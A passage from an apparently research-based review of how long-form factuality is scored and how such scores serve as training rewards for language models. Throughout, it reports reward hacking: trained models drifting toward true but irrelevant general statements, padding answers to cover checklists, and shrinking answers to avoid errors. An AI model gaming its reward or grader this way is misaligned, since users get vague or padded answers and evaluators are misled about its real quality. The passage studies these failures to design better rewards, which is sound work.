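Stronger models also omit more than they get wrong. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, tested 14 models on GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question asks what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. Each question has a list of checks for grading the answer, with 15 checks on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, fully met 55% of the checks, partly met 12%, missed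 29% and contradicted 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer, 3%, but missed 39%. Some omissions happen because the model doesn't recognise the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, Gemini's overall score rose from 58.7% to 73.7%.

### Losing the fact that matters most

If a long answer leaves out the one fact the user asked for, precision hardly changes. Wanner and colleagues tested whether coverage would reveal the loss. They reused the altered answers from their precision tests, such as the one that made Geronimo a Sioux. For each question, a model used source documents to list the points an answer should contain and labelled each one "vital" or "okay". The table shows average coverage of these points.

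| Questions and points | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer, all points | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Single-answer, vital points | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Open-ended, all points | 24.4% | 18.6% | 23.2% |
| Open-ended, vital points | 40.9% | 29.9% | 37.9% |

For questions with a single answer, removing the key fact nearly halved the coverage of vital points but reduced the number of claims by only 24%, so shorter answers don't fully explain the drop in coverage. For open-ended requests, the number of claims fell by 31% and the coverage of vital points by 27%, so the labels showed little more than that the answer was shorter.

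Coverage of vital points is a poor way to detect falsehoods. Answers that falsified the key fact covered more of the vital points than answers that omitted it, partly because the rest of the altered sentence was left unchanged. For example, the altered sentence about Geronimo called him a Sioux but still placed him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache. Precision for vital claims is a poor way to detect omissions, so a test needs both measures.

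Wanner and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, the share of answers that missed at least one vital point. For single-answer questions, removing the key fact raised this share from 54% to 68%. The 54% is surprisingly high for unaltered answers. The lists for these questions averaged about three vital points, so the model had probably labelled some background facts as vital.

### A gate instead of a list

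*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark with a simpler safeguard. Each prompt contains a document and a request that a model can answer from it. Judge models check whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and separately whether the answer addresses the request. An answer that doesn't address the request counts as inaccurate, even if all its claims are true.

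For this second decision, a judge sees a baseline answer for comparison. The judge lists the instructions in the request, including implied ones, ranks them by importance and checks the answer being judged against each. It then reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. The original benchmark had three judges and disqualified an answer only if all three found major issues. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell and gets an answer in the style of Answer B, that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue.

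The gate lowered the scores of the nine models by between 0.4 and 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. But it misses most ineligible answers. In a test on 450 answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to flag 63% of the ineligible ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. Since all three had to agree, the gate could have stopped at most the 19% that GPT-4o flagged. Jacovi and colleagues required agreement so that the gate would remove only the worst answers.

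Suppose a user supplies documents about Marsh and asks for her biography. Answer A fails because of its eight errors. The judges would probably disqualify Answer B for vagueness, and it would fail anyway because of its one false claim. Answer C gets full marks unless every judge considers giving only five facts a major failure. The gate requires a minimum level of informativeness but doesn't reward an answer for exceeding it.

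Google DeepMind (2025) has since made FACTS Grounding one of four tests in a suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. The current version of the test keeps the prompts and the gate but uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the Grounding test with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the two judges agreed with people on only 76% and 72% of 320 test answers when checking whether documents supported an answer. In March 2026, Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first in the whole suite, with an average of 67.71%.

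### Who writes the list

Samarinas and colleagues tested how much depends on the list's author. Their method, ICAT, lists the aspects of a question instead of individual facts. Coverage is the share of aspects that at least one supported claim addresses, so a false claim about the risks of coffee doesn't count as covering the risks. The overall score is

(1 + β²) · precision · coverage / (β² · precision + coverage)

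Setting this β to 1 gives the usual F1, and higher values put more weight on coverage. It is unrelated to the β in the importance formula.

ICAT's evaluation used 50 questions from a series of search-engine tests whose organisers had listed up to seven aspects for each question. Three people judged which of those aspects each answer covered. When ICAT used the organisers' list and checked claims against web search results, its coverage scores correlated with the human ones at up to 0.53. When a language model wrote the list, the correlation was at most 0.06, lower than the 0.29 for BERTScore, which compares the wording of two texts.

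Samarinas and colleagues suspect that the model's lists were better and more complete than the organisers'. They may be right, but the same answers still get almost unrelated scores from two reasonable lists for the same questions, so a coverage of 50% means little to someone who hasn't seen the list.

Wanner and colleagues point out that an open-ended answer scores well only if it resembles the documents the list was drawn from, which is unlikely for a subject with a large and varied literature.

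Samarinas and colleagues warn that a model might score too highly if it, or a similar model, wrote the list of aspects an answer should cover. In GAMUT, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the questions and drafted the lists, and it ranked first, with Gemini 3 Flash second. People revised every list and checked its sources, which should reduce any bias. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade all the answers, and the ranking didn't change. This is good evidence that Gemini doesn't favour itself as a judge, but it doesn't show that the lists are neutral, because both judges used the same ones.

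### True claims that aren't on the list

A biographer might find an important fact about Marsh in an archive that the search missed. Under F1, a claim that isn't on the list affects only precision, so the cutoff for adding it is the same as under plain precision. Answer C has a precision of 1.00, so adding any such claim that is doubtful lowers its expected score. By contrast, adding "born in London", which could match the list, raises Answer C's expected F1 if the claim has more than a 14% chance of being true. The score therefore encourages a model to guess at facts that a list is likely to contain and to leave out others that are probably true.

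GAMUT partly solves this for questions with many good answers. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, the list may require any two of seven dishes and give less credit for each additional one. About 86% of the questions have a flexible list like this. An authentic dish outside the seven still earns no credit.

This kind of check can also miss false claims. GAMUT penalises an answer for contradicting a listed fact, but not for inventing a detail about something else. FACTS Multimodal, the part of the *FACTS Leaderboard* suite that asks about images, has a broader rule. People write a list of facts for each question, and an answer must cover the essential ones without contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge. One description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it put the artist's signature in the wrong place and colour. Separate scores for coverage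 and contradictions also show differences in style between models. Gemini 3 Pro passed on coverage for 68% of questions and avoided contradictions on 57%, while GPT-5 managed 60% and 65%. They passed both tests on similar shares of questions, 46% and 44%.

### Whether "England" counts as "London"

The matching rule determines whether a vague answer can earn credit for a specific fact. *Beyond Precision* uses a strict rule, which counts a listed fact as covered only if the answer gives a careful reader enough information to be confident of it. "Born in England" therefore earns no coverage if the list has "born in London". An answer with "born in London" does cover "born in England", but it earns nothing extra because a list rewards detail only up to its own level of detail.

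GAMUT gives half credit to an answer that is right but imprecise, such as the correct genus of a plant without the species. It sorts the checks into three tiers of importance and scores each tier as

(met + 0.5 · partly met − 2 · contradicted) / (met + partly met + missed + 2 · contradicted)

The three tier scores then count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total.

Suppose a tier has six checks. The answer meets three and misses three, including Marsh's birthplace, so it scores 0.50. If the model adds that Marsh was born in London, the score rises to 0.67 if that is right and falls to 0.14 if it is wrong. Naming London therefore raises the expected score only if the model is more than 68% sure. Now suppose the model is 60% sure of London and 90% sure of England, and the judge gives "England" half credit. The expected score is 0.46 for "London" and 0.54 for "England", so the coarser claim is the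 best choice. "London" becomes better than "England" once the model is about 76% sure of it.

Half credit lets a model give a coarser answer when it is unsure, while still rewarding a specific answer when it is confident. But the judge has to decide which coarser answers deserve half credit. If "born in Europe" earned as much as "born in England", the model would have no reason to choose "England".

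### Writing to the list

A model that has seen the lists could learn to recite them. FACTS Grounding guards against this by keeping 859 of its 1,719 prompts private, whereas Meta has released GAMUT's data publicly. Keeping lists private helps only partly, because a model can also learn what lists usually contain. If they nearly always include a birthplace, education and a major award, a model can produce those for every biography and neglect what was unusual about the person.

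Flexible lists have a different weakness. A model that names fifty dishes will probably include most of the seven on the list, and GAMUT doesn't penalize the rest unless they contradict a check. Scoring precision as well as coverage would penalize the wrong guesses.

Vague claims can satisfy a list of aspects more easily than a list of facts. In ICAT, one supported claim is enough to cover an aspect, so "coffee can affect sleep" could count as much as a paragraph on how much coffee disturbs sleep and for how long. If the list for Marsh had aspects such as "education" and "career" instead of facts, Answer B could cover them with "she had teachers who influenced her" and "her work concerned living things", neither of which would earn credit against a list of specific facts.

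Training a model to cover the points on a list does no harm if the list contains what readers need. To test whether the model has learned more than one author's habits, researchers could grade its answers against a new list written by other people from different sources. If coverage rises on the original author's lists but not on the new one, the model has learned what that author tends to include.

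## What models learn when the scores become rewards

Researchers also use these scores to train models, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that score above the group's average, and less likely to write answers like the rest. Over thousands of prompts, this raises whatever the score measures, so the model becomes vaguer if vague answers score above average.

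### A reward for precision, detail and preference

For *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the reward

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ · log(1 + *F*) + μ · *R*

A fast version of VeriScore counts the supported claims, *F*, and all claims, *T*. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims scores 0 instead of causing a division by zero. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each additional claim add less than the one before. *R* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one that the untrained model wrote, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the reward depends on detail and on *R*.

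The table applies the first two terms to the three biographies of Helen Marsh.

| | Supported claims | All claims | First term | First two terms, λ = 0.01 | First two terms, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (detailed) | 32 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Answer B (vague) | 39 | 40 | **0.95** | **0.99** | **1.32** |
| Answer C (minimal) | 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

The vague answer scores highest with either weight, as it did under F1@K. If a model had written these three answers in one training step, with λ at 0.01, Answer B's reward would be 0.10 above the group's average and Answer A's would be 0.07 below it, so the step would make the model write more like Answer B.

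The preference term could correct this, but the Meta researchers set μ at 0.1. Even if Answer A beat the reference answer and Answer B lost to it, Answer A would still score lower, at 0.92 against 0.99. Only a μ above 0.17 would reverse the order. In real training, the answers in a group come from the same model and probably differ less than these two, so a bonus of 0.1 will often determine which one scores higher.

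Adding a claim raises the first term if its probability of being true exceeds *F*/(*T* + 1). This cutoff is almost the same as for plain precision when the answer is long, but the extra 1 matters more when it is very short. A single true claim has a precision of 1.00 but scores only 0.50 on this term, so the model can't get full marks with one safe sentence. The detail term lowers the cutoff further. For Answer A, the cutoff is 78% without that term, 77% with λ at 0.01 and 69% with λ at 0.1.

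### Drifting towards general truths

The Meta researchers first had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and trained it to imitate the most precise one. This raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. They then applied reinforcement learning on about 4,000 other prompts, using different versions of the reward. The results below are averages over six sets of test prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

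| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | **74.5%** | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | **54.4%** |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | **44.2** | 17.0 | 45.7% |

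When rewarded for precision alone, the model still made about 40 claims per answer, down from 46, so its answers did not become minimal like Answer C. More of the claims had support, but GPT-4o preferred the model's answers less than half the time. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

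F1@K would have hidden this problem. If we apply its formula to the averages, the model trained for precision and detail scores highest when *K* is 32, and the model in the last row scores highest when *K* is 64. But GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers to those of either of these models.

In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details about his work were not readily available, and that it could provide information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on precision and detail, though it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

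The preference term prevented most of this drift. With both precision and preference in the reward, the model scored 23 points higher on precision than the untrained model, made 23% more supported claims and had a win rate above one half. But when λ rose to 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 was not enough, and the win rate dropped to 45.7%.

The researchers also tried training on fixed pairs of answers, with the more precise answer in each pair marked as better. More precise answers tend to be shorter, so a model can learn from such pairs simply to write less. To prevent this, the researchers used only pairs of similar length. Precision reached 67.8%, with 25.7 supported claims, but the win rate was only 37.8%, so controlling for length evidently doesn't keep answers relevant.

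### A repetition with less training

Amatya and colleagues repeated the Meta experiment with a tenth of the training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual requests. The number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on factual requests, whereas the original study had reported gains. This doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that the gains in supported claims don't appear with so little training.

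Their version of the model also became less cautious with short questions. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it declined 41% of the questions instead of 81%, and its accuracy on those it attempted fell from 18% to 9%. The reward scores only the claims in long answers, so the model gets no practice at declining short questions it can't answer.

Amatya and colleagues also trained the same base model with four other published methods. FLAME, which ranks answers by precision, reduced supported claims in biographies from 12.0 to 10.6 without improving precision. FactAlign, which labels an answer as good if its F1@100 beats a threshold, left the number of supported claims and the precision nearly unchanged. Apart from the one-word answers of the FAITH-trained model, the only significant gain in the comparison was the Meta reward's 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, after a filter had removed irrelevant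 claims.

### Five rewards on two models

In *From Refuse to Richness*, a group at Peking University and Xiaomi tested whether a checklist would work better than general measures of detail. They used five different rewards to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with documents to answer from. Two language models drafted a checklist for each prompt, and a third merged the drafts into one list of at most 25 points, some required and some optional.

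The rewards combine four quantities. *G* is 1 if a judge model finds support for every factual sentence in the answer, and 0 if even one sentence lacks it. *F* is the number of supported sentences, and *R* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. *C* is coverage of the checklist:

- *C* = 0.8 · (required points covered)/(all required points), while any required point is missing
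- *C* = 0.8 + 0.2 · (optional points covered)/(all optional points), once the answer covers every required point

If a list has no optional points, an answer that covers every required point scores 0.8. Optional points add nothing until the answer covers all the required ones, so a model can't use them to make up for a missing required point.

Suppose the invented checklist for Marsh requires her profession, the research station she founded and the subject of her doctorate. Her role on the survey, her birthplace and her year of death are optional. Answer A covers all three required points and one optional point, so its *C* is 0.87. Answer B covers none of the points. Answer C gives her profession and her year of death, but only the profession counts, so its *C* is 0.27. Answer C is the only one without an error, so only its *G* is 1.

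| Reward | Answer A (detailed) | Answer B (vague) | Answer C (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | 0 | 0 | **1.00** |
| *C* | **0.87** | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.5*G* + 0.5*C* | 0.43 | 0 | **0.63** |
| 0.5*G* + 0.4*C*, before the preference bonus | 0.35 | 0 | **0.61** |

The checklist eliminates the vague answer, but both mixed rewards still favour the minimal answer over the detailed one. If Answer A had no errors, it would score 0.85 in the last row, so these rewards favour a long answer if it is entirely correct.

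Whether a model should add a claim depends heavily on whether the answer already contains a mistake. Suppose there are eight required points, and covering one more adds 0.1 to *C* and 0.04 to the reward in the last row. If the answer is certain to be correct so far, adding a claim about that point raises the expected reward only if the model is more than 93% sure of the claim. If the answer has a 20% chance of being free of errors, the cutoff is 71%. If the answer certainly contains a mistake, any chance of covering the point makes the claim worth adding, because *G* is already lost.

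The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The first three measures are averages over four tests: questions with documents, LongFact, and biographies with and without a reference text. The last two measures come from CL-bench and creative writing, which are unlike the tasks used in training. CL-bench uses its own checklists to grade answers based on supplied material. In creative writing, a judge compares each text with one written by a fixed model.

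| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| *G* (grounding only) | **0.412** | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| *G* + 0.1 log(1 + *F*) + 0.1*R* | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| 0.5*G* + 0.5*C* | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*R* (combined) | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
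| *C* (checklist only) | 0.097 | **0.546** | 36.0 | **0.159** | **0.376** |

The grounding-only reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage and the number of claims. The checklist-only reward increased coverage and more than doubled the number of claims, but the share of fully supported answers fell to less than one in ten. The combined reward improved all five measures, though its gain in fully supported answers was less than a third of the gain from the grounding-only reward.

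Most of the drop in coverage comes from one of the four tests, the biographies without a reference text. On that test, the untrained Qwen model covered about 39% of the checklist, while every trained version covered less than 5%, including the one trained only to cover checklists. The untrained DeepSeek model also covered only 5%, so the 39% looks like an anomaly. Across the other three tests, the grounding-only reward lowered coverage modestly, from 48% to 43%, while the combined reward raised it to 65%. The second reward, an adaptation of Meta's, also raised it, to 55%, so general measures of detail and preference did better than the overall averages suggest.

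On the DeepSeek model, the two rewards without a checklist led to a much larger loss of content. Both raised the share of fully supported answers from 0.206 to about 0.5, but coverage fell from 0.364 to about 0.2 and the number of claims from 19.4 to about 9. The summary and the detailed results swap the figures for these two rewards, so it isn't clear which reduced content more. The reward with a checklist, 0.5*G* + 0.5*C*, kept the share of fully supported answers at 0.499 and raised coverage to 0.457, with 17.3 claims.

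With the combined reward, the DeepSeek model scored 0.382 for fully supported answers and 0.461 for coverage in the summary, but about 0.45 and 0.44 in the detailed results. It was the only reward with a grounding term that improved this model's creative writing, though only slightly, from 0.046 to 0.058. Training only for supported sentences made both models worse at writing fiction, perhaps because they learned to say as little as possible.

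### Why one reward shortened answers and the other did not

The Meta researchers say in their introduction that rewarding factuality alone makes answers much shorter, but their own comparison of rewards doesn't show this. The grounding-only reward in *From Refuse to Richness* did shorten answers. In that paper's early runs with the DeepSeek model, length fell so sharply within a few training steps that the researchers added a fixed penalty for very short answers.

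The main difference is probably partial credit. Suppose a model is 95% sure of every claim it could make, and that errors are independent.

| | Chance that every claim is true | Expected value of *F*/(*T* + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 claims | **0.77** | 0.79 |
| 40 claims | 0.13 | **0.93** |

An all-or-nothing reward strongly favours the short answer, because each extra claim is another chance to lose the whole reward. The Meta reward favours the long one, because a single error in 40 claims lowers the reward by only about 0.02, and the 1 in the denominator reduces it more for short answers.

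Under the Meta reward, a model could gain more easily by replacing doubtful claims with safe ones than by adding more, since the number of claims hardly affects the reward in a long answer. That fits the drift towards general truths. The two studies also had different starting points, as Meta's first training step had already cut supported claims to 17.5 before reinforcement learning raised them to 30.0. Meta counted supported claims of any kind, while the other study's checklists covered particular points, so a model that replaced specific facts with general ones would improve on the first measure and do worse on the second.

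### Staying close to the original model

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also used an all-or-nothing reward, but their model lost almost no correct content. The reward is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. Training cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly by removing wrong ones, while the number of correct claims went from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7% to 53.9%.

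Wang and colleagues, from the same group as *From Refuse to Richness*, had seen a very different result in 2025, when an all-or-nothing reward cut the number of supported claims in biographies by nearly half. One likely reason for the difference is a penalty, often included in reinforcement learning, that grows as the trained model's probabilities for each word diverge from the original model's. Wang and colleagues removed this penalty, while Chen and colleagues kept it. When Chen and colleagues reduced it to a third of its strength in a separate test, their model also began to write very short, uninformative answers.

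The reward never gives the model a reason to add a claim, even a useful one. The model kept its existing detail because removing correct claims would have changed the model more than necessary. Chen and colleagues also penalised only contradictions, so the model was not penalised for a true claim that the search failed to confirm.

Training on VeriScore's precision instead reduced the share of wrong claims almost as much, from 61.9% to 40.6%, compared with 37.5% for the all-or-nothing reward. But the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 42.2%, and the model wrote more superficial, high-level text, much as Meta's model did when its reward contained only precision. A third reward, based only on a judge's rating of overall quality, increased the share of wrong claims to 65.4%. Judges rate detailed answers highly, so rewarding preference alone encourages a model to make things up.

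Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers from getting shorter. They first added a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. The number of claims hardly increased, possibly because errors in the original model's longer answers led the judge to keep choosing the shorter ones. They then rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. This lengthened the answers but produced the lowest accuracy on all three tests. The count included false claims, so a false claim raised the reward as much as a true one.

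### What a checklist leaves out

A reward based only on a checklist has the opposite fault from one based on precision, because it doesn't penalize the model for adding text. *Eat Your Precision* shows how serious this problem can become. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on medical questions and used GPT-5.4 to grade the results. Their reward, FORK, combines coverage with precision as F1 does.

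| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Length relative to untrained model | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage of the checklist | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general rules added to each list | **37.6%** | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| FORK | 32.5% | **53.2%** | 1.5 | **68.0%** |

The coverage reward produced answers nearly four times as long, and the grader almost always preferred the untrained model's answers. The general rules against unnecessary and incorrect statements were only two entries on a long list, so breaking them lowered the reward very little.

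FORK gives each point on the checklist one credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence is necessary, and counts towards precision, if its credits reach a threshold set by the grading model. If five sentences all state Marsh's profession, each gets a fifth of a credit, so repetition lowers precision.

How the reward combines precision and coverage also matters. With an ordinary average, high precision can make up for leaving things out. When this average replaced F1, coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, while precision rose only from 53.2% to 55.3%.

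*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found these failures even when judges applied the checklist correctly. A model trained on a checklist beat the original model when strong judges used the checklist, but lost when judges of the same class compared overall quality without it. The checklist rewarded completeness much more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance.

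### A checklist of what the model already knows

If a checklist asks for facts that a model doesn't know, the model may learn to guess them. Li and colleagues avoided this by making each checklist from the model's own answers. They had the untrained model answer every question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and minor details.

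If the model named London as Marsh's birthplace in one of the eight answers and Wikipedia confirmed it, London could go on the list, and the model would lose part of its reward if it later left London out. If no answer named her birthplace correctly, it would not be on the list. The method therefore comes close to separating honest abstention from omissions that only protect the score. However, the list misses any fact that the model knows but doesn't mention in any of the eight answers.

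The reward has two checklist terms, one for coverage and one for not contradicting the list. A small model also scores how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the average of these scores is the third term. Li and colleagues tested different weights for the terms on Qwen2.5-14B. In the table, precision and coverage come from LongWiki, with *K* at 32, and the win rate is against the untrained model on LongFact.

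| Terms in the reward | Precision | Coverage | F1@32 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.511 | – |
| Checklist terms only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.508 | **95.0%** |
| All three | 0.552 | **0.681** | **0.568** | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | **0.724** | 0.369 | 0.422 | 36.8% |

The truthfulness term alone nearly halved coverage, while the checklist terms alone slightly lowered precision. Together they improved both precision and coverage. The very high win rates were against a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so they are less impressive than they look. But the method also helped the ordinary chat version of the same model, raising precision from 0.548 to 0.580 and coverage from 0.548 to 0.708.

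Training a related 14B model on FActScore alone raised its precision on LongWiki from 0.532 to 0.647 but lowered its coverage from 0.503 to 0.472. Adding the number of claims to that reward raised coverage to 0.616 but lowered precision to 0.568. The full checklist method had the highest coverage of the three, 0.663, with a precision of 0.597.

Where false statements are especially harmful, weighting precision and coverage equally may not be enough. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes training a customer-support agent on claims from human operators' replies. Replacing an F1 reward with one that multiplies the score by precision reduced the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%. Switching from a rulebook-based gate to weighted criteria then lowered it to 8.1% and raised the share of cases in which the agent gave a text answer from 78.2% to 89.3%. As with the checklist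 rewards, the softer criteria led the agent to answer more often, and here they also reduced errors.

### Judges and small models

Language models supplied nearly all the rewards in these experiments and graded nearly all the results. The Meta researchers used different models for training and testing, but both stages relied on VeriScore's method. If VeriScore rejects true claims more often when they are obscure, training on it will push a model towards familiar facts, and testing with it will make that look like better factuality. The Meta researchers didn't have people check the answers because they estimated it would cost about $4 per answer. Amatya and colleagues found that checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered measured precision by about twenty points and changed the ranking of the methods.

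Whether training appears to help can depend on the judge and its instructions. *From Refuse to Richness* used two judges to measure the Qwen model's coverage on biographies with a reference text. When Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers, coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.68 after training with the grounding-only reward. When GPT-OSS-120B scored them, coverage rose from 0.36 to 0.53. In *Eat Your Precision*, changing the judge's instructions also reversed a result. One variant of FORK beat the untrained model in 21% of comparisons under the first set of instructions and in 89% under the second. FORK itself won most comparisons under both sets, 68% and 85%, so its advantage over the untrained model is more trustworthy.

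None of these studies measured how much content each claim had. The evidence that models became vaguer comes from examples, falling win rates and checklists. A direct measure, such as the Wikidata counts Goren and colleagues used, would show whether a model had replaced "London" with "England" or had only added remarks about immigration law.

Most of the trained models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, though Li and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion. Today's leading models know far more, which should weaken some of these effects. If a model is 90% sure of each claim, a biography with 40 independent claims has a 1.5% chance of passing an all-or-nothing test. At 99% the chance is 67%, so a strong model has less to gain from brevity when it writes about a famous person. On obscure subjects it will often be no surer than the small models were, so the same reward would again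 favour saying less.

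## Replacing a doubtful detail with a coarser claim

Training a model for factual precision can make it vaguer, but sometimes a vague claim is the best one available. Several methods try to make each claim as specific as the model's knowledge allows. Scoring these methods requires measuring both how much of the text is true and how much information it still contains.

### Several right answers to one question

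In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year is correct, so the model had apparently learned it and made up the rest. A test that accepts only the full date would mark "1958" wrong, so a model would score no better by stopping at the year.

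They therefore gave each question a list of right answers, from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer is accurate if it matches any entry, and its informativeness is

e^(−λ(*i* − 1))

where *i* is the position of the most specific entry it matches. A wrong answer scores 0. Here λ sets how quickly the credit falls, and has nothing to do with the charge for errors in earlier formulas. With λ at 0.5, the town earns 1, the county 0.61 and the country 0.37. Moving one step down the list is worthwhile if it multiplies the chance of being right by more than e^λ, or 1.65. A model with a 40% chance of naming the right town and a 90% chance of naming the right county should name the county.

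Each step to a coarser claim lowers the credit by the same proportion, however much information is lost. Adding "south-east England" to the list would therefore lower the credit for "England", even though "England" would be just as informative as before.

Yona and colleagues also proposed a method for producing such answers, DRAG, which samples several answers to a question and uses a language model to write the most specific thing they have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing useful. For Bils, the result should be "1958". Ordinary answers scored little better when coarser answers were accepted, because models nearly always gave full detail even when it was wrong. With DRAG, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for obscure subjects, about which the models had evidently learned something but not the details.

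### Selective Abstraction, step by step

DRAG suits questions with a one-line answer. Selective Abstraction, the method in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, handles long answers one claim at a time. Suppose a model writes that Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on 24 July 1897.

1. The model splits its answer into atomic claims. Earhart was American, she was an aviator, and she was born on 24 July 1897.
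2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100, with a short reason for each rating.
3. For every claim rated below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of coarser versions. Each step generalises one detail, and each version must follow from the one before. The last step is to leave the claim out.
4. It rates each version, taking its rating of the original claim as a starting point. The method then selects the most specific version rated above the threshold.
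5. The model turns the selected claims back into readable text.

The confidence ratings in this ladder are invented.

| Version of the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Earhart was born on 24 July 1897 | 62 |
| Earhart was born in July 1897 | 71 |
| Earhart was born in 1897 | 88 |
| Earhart was born in the 1890s | 96 |
| Earhart was born in the nineteenth century | 99 |

With a threshold of 85, the text gives the year of birth, and with a threshold of 95 it gives the decade. A method that could only delete doubtful claims would omit the birth date entirely in both cases.

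The ladders seem to work as intended. Goren and colleagues read 582 steps and found that in 96% of them the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it. In an evaluation by language models, the rebuilt text fully preserved 96% of the selected claims and distorted 0.2%.

### Plotting error against retained information

Raising the threshold removes information along with errors. Goren and colleagues measure the error rate as the share of claims for which a checker finds no support on Wikipedia. They measure retained information as the edited answer's total content divided by the original's, using their Wikidata counts to estimate content.

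Answer A shows that replacing false claims with coarser ones can preserve more information than deleting them. Its 40 claims have a total information content of 12.0, and eight of them are false. Deleting those eight lowers the error rate from 20% to 0 and leaves 9.6, or 80% of the information. Replacing each of them with a true but coarser claim whose content is 0.10 also lowers the error rate to 0, but leaves 87%.

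A real system can't identify false claims with certainty, so it also makes some true claims vaguer and leaves some false ones unchanged. One published example is a biography of the film director George Cukor written by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

| Threshold | Error rate | Retained information | Cukor's birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 100% | 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota |
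| 75 | 38% | 68% | the 1890s in St. Paul, Minnesota |
| 98 | 17% | 18% | the 1890s |

Cukor was born in New York in July 1899. At a threshold of 75, the birth date in the model's biography became true, but the false birthplace remained because the model assigned it too much confidence. At 98, the biography no longer gave a birthplace, and it ended with the statement that late in life "Cukor was an older adult".

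Plotting the error rate against retained information for every threshold gives a curve, and a lower curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. If the curve runs from 0 to 100% of the information, the area equals the average error rate across those levels.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biography requests from FActScore and 76 prompts from LongFact. The table gives the area, multiplied by 100, first for deleting doubtful claims and then for coarsening them.

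| Model | FActScore | Reduction | LongFact | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
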